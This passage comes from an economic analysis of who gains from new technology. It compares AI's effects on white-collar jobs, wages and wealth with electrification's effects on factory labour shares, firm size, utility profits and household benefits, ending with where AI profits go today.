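White-collar employment overall has also been weak. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the whole economy.

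The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends on the trend used for comparison. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the old trend had continued. Growth only two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower since 2019 would account for the whole difference, and such a slowdown could have many causes.

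More recently, however, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the rate of job openings in October was the highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, which are among the fields most exposed to AI. But the hiring rate did not rise, and hiring is a better measure of demand for workers because openings are easy to advertise, especially if AI writes the ads.

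The advantage of having a degree was shrinking before AI. According to a summary by All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the gap in unemployment between young college graduates and young high-school graduates is the narrowest since the late 1970s. The gap has narrowed mainly because graduates have been taking longer to find jobs for decades, a trend that predates the pandemic and AI. Autor, Goldin and Katz also found that growth in demand for graduates slowed after about 2000. AI may have worsened a job market that was already weak for graduates.

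Unlike these job figures, the college premium measures pay. It can stay high while fewer young graduates find graduate work if it mostly reflects the pay of people hired years ago. An average across all graduates could therefore be one of the last measures to show an effect of AI.

### Narrower pay gaps, wider wealth gaps

AI could reduce inequality in pay and still make the rich richer. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) explore this with a model of the British economy in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. The jobs they classify as most exposed to AI account for 30% of hours worked. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income have one of these jobs, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. But high earners also own most of the shares and other assets that would pay more if firms needed more capital.

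Suppose a consultant earns £100,000 and has £500,000 in shares that return 4% a year, while a cleaner earns £20,000 and owns nothing. AI then cuts the consultant's pay by 5% and raises the return on shares to 6%. The consultant's pay falls from 5 times the cleaner's to 4.75 times, so pay is more equal. But the consultant's total income rises from £120,000 to £125,000, and the consultant will probably put some of the extra into more shares.

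The table shows changes in the Gini coefficient, measured from 0 to 100, in the full model. "Earlier automation" means machines and software that took over routine work.

| | Inequality in wages | Inequality in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |

The wage result depends on AI replacing tasks done by highly paid workers. Rockall and colleagues find that AI is also most likely to help those workers in their jobs. When they include this, high earners lose less, low earners gain less or even lose, and wage inequality may not fall. Wealth inequality still rises markedly. Ramírez and colleagues give another reason to doubt that wage inequality will fall. They expect more than 70% of the jobs in declining occupations to be in the worst-paid two-fifths, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Many of those workers are cheap to employ but do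 work that software can take over completely.

The model is a better guide to who is affected than to how much. Rockall and colleagues assume that AI and earlier automation each affect 30% of working hours, so the sizes of the effects in the table depend partly on that assumption. In another version, firms choose how much AI to adopt, and they adopt much more because replacing highly paid work saves more money. A 15% tax on capital lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points in that version but cuts output by 27%. Such a large loss suggests that adoption in the model is extremely sensitive to cost, so the result is a weak basis for tax policy.

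Something similar happened in the 1920s. The pay gap between white-collar and manual workers narrowed while the top 1%'s share of income rose, though much of that rise was a recovery from the war.

### Falling pay offers in Beijing

In Beijing, pay seems to have fallen in the neighbourhoods where employers most wanted educated workers. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5 million online job postings from 2018 to 2024. The researchers had five language models rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then averaged the ratings for the jobs advertised in each neighbourhood. The most exposed neighbourhoods are the technology, finance and business districts.

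The researchers compare wages before and after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods that were more or less exposed to AI in 2018. In a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed than another, advertised pay was about 14% lower in 2023 and 2024 than it would otherwise have been. Pay in the two kinds of neighbourhood had moved in parallel in the two years before 2022, which makes a cause around the time of ChatGPT's release more likely. The researchers call the result a "high-skill trap", because employers in the more exposed neighbourhoods kept advertising more jobs for educated people while the pay for those jobs fell.

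Two proposed explanations are that AI made skilled tasks easier for less educated people and that too many qualified applicants competed for the work that remained. In simple comparisons, the link between AI exposure and pay does worsen as education and competition rise. But the before-and-after method gives no statistically significant result for either explanation. The estimated effect for 2024 alone isn't significant either, so the fall may have been temporary.

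China's government was also restricting technology companies from 2021, and wages in the most exposed districts peaked that year, before ChatGPT was released. The study by He and colleagues allows for the restrictions using each neighbourhood's share of jobs in information technology, but this would miss damage to the banks and law firms that served those companies.

In the United States, employers seem to have hired fewer young people at the same pay, while employers in Beijing offered lower pay. Part of the difference may come from the data, because a job posting shows what a firm will pay its next hire, whereas payroll records include everyone it already employs, and few firms cut the pay of existing staff.

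### What should schools teach?

When American towns built high schools in the 1910s, they knew fairly well what to teach, because offices, shops and the newer factories needed many of the same skills. A graduate who couldn't find work in one could look in another.

Until recently, computing looked like the modern equivalent. But enrolment in computing courses at American colleges has recently been falling.

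Avoiding computing is a reasonable response to a poor market for junior programmers, but a student who starts a degree in 2026 will look for work in about 2030. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman showed how this delay produced cycles in American engineering. High salaries attracted students, who pushed salaries down when they graduated together. Lower salaries then put off the next students, which created a shortage. In the model by Adão and colleagues, young people know how pay will change over their whole careers, but real students have to guess, and AI is changing too quickly for last year's starting salaries to help them much.

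Even a good choice of subject of study would change the workforce slowly. If new entrants replace one worker in 36 each year, as in that model, they will make up only about a quarter of the workforce after ten years. Slow turnover was less of a problem in the factories of 1910, because older workers could move into the new jobs without going back to school.

Whatever subject students choose, school probably cannot replace the first few years of an office job. A junior auditor learns which figures look suspicious by checking hundreds of accounts, work that a firm can now give to AI. Each firm would like to hire experienced auditors in 2035, but none has much reason to pay for training someone who may leave for a rival. American medicine has a similar problem and deals with it through residencies, in which new doctors work under supervision and the government covers part of the hospital's costs.

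## Did factory owners gain more from electricity than their workers did?

Electrified factories in North Carolina paid their workers more than other factories did, but their output per worker was higher by an even larger percentage. The labour share, the fraction of output paid to workers, was therefore lower at electrified factories, as we would expect if owners gained more than workers. But some of the rest pays for materials, new machinery and power, so it doesn't all go to owners.

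### Pay and output at electrified plants

The labour share equals average pay divided by output per worker, so we can work out how the share changed from the gaps in pay and output. For factories outside textiles, Damron writes in the text that these gaps are about 16% for pay and over 30% for output. But the estimates in the results table are 0.389 and 0.545 in logs, which correspond to 48% and 72%.

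| | Pay per worker | Output per worker | Implied change in labour share | Estimated change in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described in the text | +16% | over +30% | at least −11% | "about 4%" |
| All factories, from the results table | +48% | +72% | −14% | −3.7 percentage points |
| Same factories followed over time | +17% | +25% | −6% | −1.7 percentage points |

The last row is the best guide to electricity's effect, because the larger gaps are probably due in large part to which factories chose to electrify.

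The "about 4%" is 3.7 percentage points. If that is a 14% fall, the labour share started at about 26%. The last row, where a 6% fall is about 1.7 points, implies a similar starting share. The share is this low because Damron divides wages by the full value of output, including materials.

Suppose a worker without electricity makes goods worth $1,000 a year and earns $260. The estimates in the last row imply that electrification raises output to about $1,246 and pay to about $303. The worker gets $43 of the extra $246. If materials cost half the value of output, another $123 goes to materials. That leaves $80 for power, machinery, lenders and the owner, so the owner could gain more or less than the worker.

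The 1.7-point fall is also uncertain. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, a range that includes both zero and the 3.7-point estimate.

Heavier investment explains part of the lower labour share. When Damron controls for capital per worker, power, factory size and the share of women, the gap shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 2.5. Doubling capital per worker was associated with a labour share almost 4 percentage points lower, whatever the source of power.

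The cotton mills didn't report total wages, but their top wages suggest a similar result. Output per worker rose by about 10% when a mill electrified, and pay for the best-paid men rose by about 4.5%. If nobody else's pay rose faster and the mix of workers stayed the same, the labour share fell by at least 5% of its original level.

### How the national labour share could still rise

Fiszbein and colleagues also find a lower labour share of value added, which excludes the cost of materials. As in their work on productivity, they compare industries near hydropower with the same industries farther away. In 1910, if one industry used 2.7 times as much power per dollar of output as another, its labour share near hydropower was about 8% to 10% lower than the gap between the same two industries elsewhere would predict. A share of 50%, for example, would fall to about 45% or 46%. They write that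 the fall was statistically significant only in 1920, but in their table it is significant only in 1910. The estimates for 1900, 1920 and 1930 are also negative, but each is too uncertain to rule out zero.

Fiszbein and colleagues note that the national labour share was rising in the early twentieth century, though they give no figures. Both can be true, because their method removes anything that raised the labour share everywhere. Suppose two factories start out identical and one of them electrifies. It takes on 10% more workers and raises pay by 15%, and the steam factory has to match the raise to keep its own workers. (The numbers are invented.)

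| | Value added | Wages | Left for the owner and other costs | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each factory before | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 60% |
| Electrified factory after | $130,000 | $76,000 | $54,000 | 58% |
| Steam factory after | $100,000 | $69,000 | $31,000 | 69% |
| Both factories after | $230,000 | $145,000 | $85,000 | 63% |

The labour share is 11 points lower at the electrified factory than at its steam-powered rival, but the overall labour share has risen from 60% to 63%. Workers at both factories are better off, and the owner who kept steam is worse off.

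The steam factory will probably either convert too or close. Competition can then pass the gain on to buyers, as in the chair factory, and the labour share at electrified factories recovers. The estimated gap is larger for 1910 than for 1920, which would fit this explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap shrank.

Other changes could have raised labour's share of national income even without electricity. Labour became scarce when mass immigration ended. The move out of farming also affects the figures, because a farmer's income is partly a return on land and equipment, while a factory worker's is all wages. When a farmer took a factory job, more of the country's income counted as pay, even if the farmer earned no more.

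### Large firms added fewer jobs

The share of the gain that reached workers and buyers seems to have depended on firm size. Fiszbein and colleagues used output per firm in 1890 to divide each county's industries into those with large firms and those with small ones. The table shows, in log points, the extra growth since 1890 near hydropower for an industry that used 2.7 times as much power as another.

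| Year | Output per worker, large firms | Output per worker, small firms | Jobs, large firms | Jobs, small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | +5 | −2 | −6 | +18 |
| 1910 | +1 | +3 | +8 | +7 |
| 1920 | +8 | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| 1930 | +9 | +8 | +3 | +39 |
| 1940 | +5 | +6 | +12 | +39 |

Cheap electricity led to many more jobs where firms were small. Where firms were large, output per worker rose in most years but employment grew much less. This contrast does not appear in 1910, and the difference in job growth in 1940 could be due to chance.

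Fiszbein and colleagues think large firms raised their markups, the gap between the price of a product and the cost of making one more unit. A large firm has less reason than a small one to cut its price. It already has many of the customers, so a price cut wins fewer new ones from rivals and gives a discount to everyone who would have bought anyway.

The most profitable price is cost × e / (e − 1), where e is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose electricity lets both kinds of firm make each unit with 10% less labour, which cuts the cost from $1.00 to $0.90. The small firm's e stays at 4, while the large firm's falls from 3 to 2.6 as it runs out of new customers to attract.

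| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price before | $1.33 | $1.50 |
| Price after | $1.20 | $1.46 |
| Change in sales | +52% | about +7% |
| Change in jobs | +37% | about −3% |

The large firm keeps most of the saving, while the small firm's customers get a 10% discount and its town gets more jobs.

Fiszbein and colleagues could not observe markups between 1890 and 1940, because the census tables for those years give the value of output but not the quantity. In an earlier census sample that recorded both, they found that larger firms had higher markups. The lack of price data also affects the productivity figures, which measure output in dollars. If a large firm raises its markup, its output per worker rises even if its workers produce no more. Output per worker at small firms looks flat if they pass their savings on to customers, even though each worker produces more. Part of the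 apparent difference in productivity could therefore come from large firms keeping gains that small firms passed on.

Electricity also seems to have widened the differences between industries. The number of firms fell in industries where firms were already large and rose in those where firms were small. The decline in middle-skill jobs was also clearest in industries with large firms, so craftsmen lost the most where owners probably had the most power over prices.

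### Why purchased power favoured small factories

A technology can also affect how profits are divided among owners. Reichardt (2025), in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*, argues that steam concentrated profits in a few large factories and that purchased electricity spread them out. The argument depends on scale bias, the degree to which a technology helps large firms relative to small ones.

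Reichardt explains scale bias through fixed and marginal costs. A fixed cost is the same however much a factory makes, while marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a steam engine costs $1,400 a year plus 10 cents of coal per unit, and purchased power costs $10 a year plus 20 cents per unit. A workshop that makes 5,000 units a year pays $1,900 with steam and $1,010 with purchased power. A factory that makes 50,000 pays $6,400 with steam and $10,010 with purchased power. The workshop therefore gains when purchased power becomes available, while the factory keeps its steam engine and faces a new competitor.

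Actual costs followed this pattern. In the 1870s, a 50-horsepower steam engine cost about $1,378 a year before fuel, equal to the yearly wages of three or four unskilled workers. The fixed cost of an electric motor of the same size was about 2% of one worker's yearly wage. The table gives the total yearly cost per horsepower, including coal or electricity. The columns use different currencies and dates, so costs can be compared only within a column.

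| Capacity | Steam engine (1874 dollars) | Motor on purchased power (1925 pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 horsepower | $176 | £19 |
| 10 horsepower | $109 | £19 |
| 50 horsepower | $52 | £18 |
| 100 horsepower | $36 | £17 |

A steam engine needed an engineer, whose wages made up over 60% of the cost of a 5-horsepower engine but only about 20% of the cost of a 100-horsepower one. Small engines also burned more than twice as much coal per unit of power as large ones. In slides about the research, Reichardt puts the average steam engine in the United States in 1909 at 93.4 horsepower and the average electric motor at 8.5.

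### From factory size to inequality

In Reichardt's model, people choose between working for a wage and trying to start a business, without knowing in advance how good they will be at it. They keep trying until the expected profit equals the wage:

chance of success × average profit of a successful owner = wage

If one in ten aspiring owners succeeds, the average owner must earn ten times the wage. Purchased power lets less productive owners survive, so perhaps one in five succeeds and the average owner earns only five times the wage. Steam has the opposite effect. In the model, as long as firms also keep using older technologies, a new one favours large firms if its fixed cost is higher than all of theirs, and small firms if its fixed cost is lower than all of theirs.

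We can't use the model to tell whether owners as a group gained more than workers, because it in effect holds the labour share constant. Suppose 1,000 workers earn $600 each and owners share $400,000 in profits. With 20 owners, each gets $20,000, or 33 times a worker's pay. With 40, each gets $10,000, or 17 times a worker's pay, but the labour share is still 60%. Reichardt's argument is therefore compatible with Damron's lower labour share, since total profits could have grown while more owners shared them.

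Reichardt tests the argument with American census figures by state and industry from 1850 to 1947. Like the studies that use distance to hydropower, this one relies on geography, since coal was cheaper in some states and hydropower in others. Between 1860 and 1890, a 1% increase in steam power per worker raised the number of workers in the average factory by about 1.1%. Between 1900 and 1939, a 1% increase in purchased electricity per worker lowered it by about 0.4%. The ratio of average profit to the average wage also rose with steam power, by about 1.1%, and fell with electricity, by about 0.5%.

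Two checks support these results. Factory size in states with more hydropower potential followed the same trend as elsewhere until electric motors arrived. In industries that used little power, neither coal nor hydropower had any noticeable effect on factory size.

The size of the steam effect is less certain than its direction. The data are consistent with anything from about 0.2% to 1.9%. Reichardt also measures steam power on a scale that behaves like a logarithm only when the amounts are large. For a factory with one horsepower per worker, the same estimate implies an increase of about 0.75% rather than 1.1%. The result for profits and electricity is weaker still, because hydropower potential only weakly predicts the use of purchased electricity in that part of the data.

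### Dutch fortunes

Reichardt studies wealth directly, using Dutch inheritance tax records from 1879 to 1927 for five provinces with slightly over half of the country's population. Reichardt says the records cover over a million deceased people, but the paper lists fortunes for only 380,131. Most of the others presumably left too little to be taxed, so the figures describe inequality within roughly the richest fifth.

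The records were handwritten, so Reichardt trained software to read them and checked whether assets minus debts equalled the net worth on the form. After a second program reread the doubtful records, the figures matched exactly in 91.5% of cases. Reichardt also hand-checked the large fortunes that still didn't add up.

Wealth became more concentrated in towns that used more steam. If the share of a town's factory workers in steam-powered plants was 20 percentage points higher, the richest 1%'s share of wealth rose by about 4 percentage points more by the 1920s (the average share was 21%). In towns where more workers were in plants that relied on purchased electricity, the richest 1%'s share fell relative to other towns.

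In the textile city of Enschede, the increase in wealth inequality came almost entirely from factory owners. Reichardt used surnames to identify members of 22 textile families, who made up 2.6% of the people in the records. Without them, inequality did not rise. But the list of families comes from a modern history of the Dutch textile barons, and choosing families now remembered as successful makes it more likely that removing them will remove the increase. The case is still good evidence that large fortunes came from owning factories, though it concerns steam rather than electricity.

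### What does Reichardt's comparison show about electricity?

Reichardt counts a factory that generated its own electricity as a steam user, even if every machine had its own motor (unit drive). By 1939, about two-thirds of the capacity of factories' own engines and water wheels went to generating electricity. The results therefore apply to buying power from a utility, and a large factory could get all the benefits of unit drive without buying power.

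Reichardt treats this as an advantage, because motors should change the demand for skill in the same way wherever the electricity comes from. But Goldin and Katz found a much weaker link between electricity use and workers' schooling at factories that generated their own power. Purchased power may therefore have affected skill as well as scale, in which case Reichardt's comparison would mix the two effects.

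The census also counts establishments, not firms. If a company closes one large steam-powered plant and opens three small electric ones, the average establishment shrinks, but the same people still own the plants. Profit per establishment falls too, even if the company earns more in total.

The cost figures for motors are based on a single electricity price for all customers, but utilities often charged large customers less. If a 100-horsepower customer paid half as much per unit as a 5-horsepower one, its cost per horsepower would be a little under half as high. With steam, the larger engine's cost per horsepower was about a fifth of the smaller one's. Purchased power would therefore still have reduced small factories' cost disadvantage, but by less than Reichardt's figures suggest.

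Damron's evidence seems to point the other way. Larger cotton mills were more likely to electrify, which Damron concludes rules out the theory that small factories adopted electricity first because steam didn't suit them. But the two studies measure different things. Damron counts any use of electricity and follows existing mills from 1905 to 1926, when a large mill could more easily pay for the conversion. Reichardt finds that by 1929 factories of nearly all sizes used motors about equally often, and that small ones mostly relied on purchased power. Large mills may have converted first, with small ones catching up once power lines reached them. Since Damron finds no significant change in employment at mills that electrified, any fall in average factory size probably came from new small factories rather than from old ones shrinking.

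The Dutch results are weaker evidence about electricity than about steam. Reichardt measures each town's power use only in 1930, after the wealth records end. People who died in the 1920s had built up their fortunes over decades, mostly before purchased electricity was common. Reichardt predicts each town's power use from its industries in 1816, in case inequality affected the choice of power. But this method largely compares textile towns with towns that made clothing or cigars, and textile fortunes could have grown for other reasons, such as exports.

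The towns with more electricity also tended to have less steam, so the two Dutch results are partly the same result. When Reichardt holds constant the share of workers without any power, inequality rises more in steam towns than in electric ones. That supports the claim that electricity led to less inequality than steam, but it doesn't show that electricity made any town more equal than the town would have been without electricity.

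### Returns to capital in the 1920s

An owner's return depends on how much capital the business needs as well as on the labour share. Before wear and tax, it is:

return on capital = (1 − labour share) × output / capital

Suppose a factory has $200,000 of capital, value added of $100,000 and a labour share of 60%. Its owners keep $40,000, a 20% return on their capital. If a better layout lets the factory produce the same output with $180,000 of capital, the return rises to about 22%. If the labour share then rises to 64%, the return falls back to 20%. Owners in the 1920s could therefore have used their capital more efficiently without earning a higher return on it.

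David and Wright found that capital per unit of output fell in most manufacturing industries in the 1920s. The local evidence on electricity is less encouraging for owners. Fiszbein and colleagues found that capital per worker had risen by 8.6 log points by 1920 and output per worker by 10.0, so capital per unit of output hardly changed. Capital per worker and output per worker had also risen together in 1900 and 1910. Damron finds that capital per dollar of output fell by about 7% when cotton mills electrified, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

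These figures could understate the benefit. Firms often valued their plant at what they had paid for it, and prices roughly doubled during and just after the First World War, so a new electric plant would look more expensive than an identical one from 1910. The hydropower comparison also has no capital figures after 1920, so it can't show whether the new plants of the 1920s used capital better.

Share prices rose far more than output did. The Dow Jones index of industrial companies went from about 64 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929. It then fell to 41 in July 1932, so an investor who bought at the 1921 low and held until then had lost about a third, before dividends. The boom is weak evidence of what factories earned from electricity, because easy credit and speculation also drove it, and the index covered only a few large companies.

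Motors alone were also unlikely to make a company more valuable for long, because its rivals could buy them too. The economic historian Tom Nicholas found that investors in the 1920s valued companies' patents much more highly than investors had in the 1910s. Unlike a motor, a patent gave its owner something that rivals could not copy for some years.

### Old factories and new ones

The owners of new factories probably stood to gain more than the owners of old ones. Damron finds smaller gains at established factories than across all factories, and thinks this is because the full benefits required a redesign or a new building. But selection affects the figures for all factories, so they don't show how large an advantage new factories had.

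Old factories could also lose value even if they still worked as well as before. In the invented mill example, a newcomer with steam needs $70,000 a year to cover running costs and the cost of the plant, so competition would keep a mill's yearly income at about that level. An existing steam mill costs $50,000 a year to run, which leaves $20,000 to pay for the building and engine. A newcomer with electricity needs only $60,000. Once enough of these newcomers have entered, prices fall until the old mill also takes in $60,000. The owner is still right not to convert, but now has only $10,000 a year to pay for the building and engine.

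This happened faster where newcomers could enter easily. Fiszbein and colleagues find that the number of firms grew where firms were small and power was cheap, so existing owners there probably soon faced lower prices. Where a few large firms dominated, an owner could keep an old plant profitable for longer, or convert it and keep more of the savings.

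## Who kept the profits from supplying electricity, and who is keeping them in AI?

Regulated power companies earned steady profits for most of the twentieth century, and the companies that made their equipment also did well. But people who bought utility shares at the top of the 1920s boom lost most of their money, and falling prices passed much of the benefit to customers. The saying that nobody grew rich generating electricity is therefore only partly true. In AI, the largest profits so far have gone to an equipment maker, the chip company Nvidia.

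### Selling equipment, then power

In the 1880s the electrical business consisted largely of selling lamps, dynamos and wiring. Samuel Insull ran Thomas Edison's factory at Schenectady, where the workforce grew from 200 to 6,000 in six years, according to *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005). Edison's business then merged with its main competitor to become General Electric. From 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse, its remaining large rival, shared their patents, which made it hard for newcomers to compete with either.

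Equipment makers still depended on their customers' survival. Young power companies had little cash and often paid partly in their own shares and bonds. In the panic of 1893, General Electric had to sell many of these at a heavy loss. Nvidia takes a similar risk when it invests in AI companies that buy its chips.

Insull thought there was more money in selling power than in selling equipment. In 1892 he left to run Chicago Edison, one of about thirty companies with central power stations in the city, and borrowed $250,000 to buy a large block of its shares. Big stations produced power more cheaply than small ones, so the company that grew fastest could undercut the rest. By 1907 Insull had bought 20 other utilities, according to Brewminate's *Powering a Generation*. He often turned their generating stations into substations and supplied everyone from large steam turbines.

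He also looked for customers who used power at different times of day. Suppose each kilowatt of capacity costs $20 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. If customers use it a quarter of the time, capacity adds about 0.9 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. If streetcars, factories and homes together use it half the time, capacity adds less than 0.5 cents.

### How regulators set a utility's profit

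Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate utilities in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon followed. Insull supported the commissions because many cities wanted to take over their power companies, and regulation seemed the lesser evil. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) quotes him as writing in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted".

In the standard form of this regulation, a utility may collect:

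revenue = running costs, wear and taxes + allowed return × value of its equipment

For example, a utility with $100 million of equipment, $22 million of yearly costs and an allowed return of 8% can collect $30 million a year. If it sells a billion kilowatt-hours that year, the average price is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a factory doubles its output without using more power, the utility collects nothing extra. This is why Kshirsagar thinks utilities could not capture what their customers gained.

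The formula also protects the utility, because customers with no other supplier have to cover its costs even in a bad year. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that the formula gives utilities a reason to build too much. If the allowed return is 8% and a utility can borrow at 5%, every unnecessary $1 million of equipment earns its shareholders another $30,000 a year.

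It is unclear how much the early commissions lowered prices. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states that regulated early with states that did not and could not detect an effect, though their estimates were too rough to rule one out. Large factories had better protection from high prices because they could run their own generators, an alternative households lacked. Utilities have traditionally given their largest customers the lowest prices.

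Supplying power is still profitable. Investor-owned American utilities kept as profit about 15 cents of every dollar they collected in 2025, according to Phenomenal World. Regulators allow them to earn about 9.7% on shareholders' money, compared with about 5% on government bonds, even though a utility with a local monopoly runs fewer risks than most businesses.

### How a modest return became a fortune

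The great utility fortunes came from holding companies, which owned shares in utilities rather than owning power stations directly. By 1929 they controlled the utilities that generated over 82% of privately produced power, and the three largest groups accounted for more than 45%.

Suppose a utility has $100 million of capital, with $50 million in bonds that pay 5%, $30 million in preferred shares that pay a fixed 6%, and $20 million in ordinary shares, which get whatever is left. A holding company buys all the ordinary shares, raising the $20 million by selling its own bonds, preferred shares and ordinary shares in the same proportions. Its ordinary shareholders therefore put in only $4 million but control the whole utility.

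| Utility's yearly profit before interest | Return on the utility's ordinary shares | Return on the holding company's ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 18.5% | 71% |
| $6 million | 8.5% | 21% |
| $4.5 million | 1% | None, and it can't pay its bondholders in full |

A utility that earns only 8% on its capital can therefore make its ultimate owners very rich. In the last row, the utility still covers its own payments while the holding company goes bankrupt.

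Insull's group had several such layers, and he had also borrowed against shares in his own companies to buy out a rival investor. When share prices fell, he could not repay the loans. According to Cudahy and Henderson, about 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders lost their money when the group collapsed in 1932. Most had thought their savings were safe. The power stations kept running after the collapse, and courts cleared Insull and his executives in every case.

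Holding companies could also get round state limits on utility profits by selling engineering and management services to their own utilities. The fees counted as running costs, which customers had to cover. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up the largest groups and brought the rest under federal supervision. Congress repealed it in 2005 (Brent, 2023, *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*).

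The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell from about 145 in September 1929 to about 10 in April 1942, a loss of 93% before dividends. Over the same period the index of industrial companies, many of which used a lot of electricity, lost 76%. Utility shares were greatly overpriced in September 1929, so their loss reflects the starting date as well as the weakness of the business. People who owned a local utility for decades and collected its dividends did much better.

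### What households gained

American households used far more electricity as it became cheaper. These averages come from industry statistics, and the yearly bill is price times use.

| Year | Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly use per household with electricity | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 7.5 cents | 339 kilowatt-hours | $25 |
| 1930 | 6.0 cents | 547 kilowatt-hours | $33 |
| 1940 | 3.8 cents | 952 kilowatt-hours | $36 |
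| 1950 | 2.9 cents | 1,830 kilowatt-hours | $53 |

We can estimate households' consumer surplus gain from these figures. Between 1930 and 1940 the price fell by 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which saved the average household $12 a year on the 547 kilowatt-hours it already used. The household also used another 405, which it valued at between 3.8 and almost 6 cents each. On average, these were worth about 1.1 cents more than they cost, or $4.50 in total. The household therefore gained about $16 a year, half of its 1930 bill.

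The second part of the estimate is rough, because people also used more electricity as refrigerators improved. General prices fell by about a sixth over the decade too, so the gain would have been smaller if electricity prices had fallen only that much. The estimate leaves out what may be the largest gain, which went to families that replaced their kerosene lamps with electric light.

The industry preferred to talk about bills. In a 1931 debate over regulating holding companies, Samuel Insull's brother Martin pointed to the modest average electric bill (*Martin Insull's 1931 PUF article*, Public Utilities Fortnightly). But a bill can be small because a high price leads people to use little electricity. When the price fell by over a third in the next decade, households used 74% more electricity.

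Prices fell partly because power stations grew larger, and probably also because of public power. Franklin Roosevelt wanted government-owned suppliers such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to be a "yardstick" for what power ought to cost. The economic historian William Emmons found that competition from such suppliers did more for customers than ordinary state regulation.

The TVA still has lower prices than about 80% of the hundred largest American utilities, and publicly owned utilities charged households less than investor-owned ones did in every year from 2000 to 2024. This doesn't prove that publicly owned utilities are better run, because they generally pay no income tax, borrow more cheaply and often have first claim on power from federal dams.

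### How much of the value do innovators keep?

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates what firms earn from innovation beyond a normal return on their capital. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, which summarizes an earlier version of that paper, reports that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total gain after the Second World War. The rest went to buyers, including other businesses.

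Nordhaus infers this from how profits and prices move when productivity grows. If innovators kept the whole gain, their profits would rise and prices would stay the same. He estimates that they keep only about 7% of it at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

Suppose an innovation saves society $1 a year for ever. If the innovator keeps a share *a* in the first year, which shrinks at a rate *λ*, and future money loses value at a rate *r*, the innovator's profits are worth a / (r + λ) today. The whole gain is worth 1 / r. Dividing one by the other gives:

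share kept = a × r / (r + λ)

The table uses 9% for *r*. The first row reproduces Nordhaus's result, and the others show how it would change.

| Share kept at first | How fast it shrinks each year | Share kept overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 5.4% |

An innovator with a very profitable lead can therefore still end up with little if rivals copy it quickly, as in the last row.

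The 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, so a firm with strong patents or scarce equipment could keep much more. It also comes from data that end around 2001. American companies' after-tax profits rose from 5.8% of national output in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*). Innovation may not have caused this rise, but the rise makes it less safe to assume that innovators still keep as little as they did.

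Nordhaus used a similar calculation to question the share prices of the late 1990s. "New economy" firms gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. In one example, these firms make up 5% of the economy and triple their productivity growth, from 5% to 15% a year. They would still have to keep about 90% of the gains to justify the $6 trillion increase.

### Where the money in AI goes

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, almost four times as much as an American utility makes. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres.

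At that rate, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year. If this were 7% of the value its chips create, that value would be about $3.7 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American output. There is little sign of gains on that scale yet, since nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. So Nvidia is probably keeping much more than 7% of today's gains. It can do this because cloud companies and AI labs are buying chips for gains they expect later. If those gains don't arrive, much of Nvidia's profit will have come from its customers' investors.

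Figures for the other layers are harder to compare, because companies report different things and some of these numbers are over a year old.

| Layer | Example | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia: $65.3 billion net profit on $115.8 billion of revenue | Quarter reported in November 2026 |
| Cloud | Amazon's cloud division: $11.4 billion operating profit on $33 billion of revenue | Third quarter of 2025 |
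| Models | OpenAI: $4.3 billion of revenue, $6.7 billion spent on research and development alone | First half of 2025 |
| Users | American consumers: about $97 billion of value beyond what they paid | 2024 |

The cloud business was very profitable before the AI boom, and much of Amazon's profit still comes from ordinary computing. OpenAI's figures, which The Information reported, show that it was spending heavily to grow. Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic have risen very quickly since then, so we can't tell from the table whether either is profitable now.

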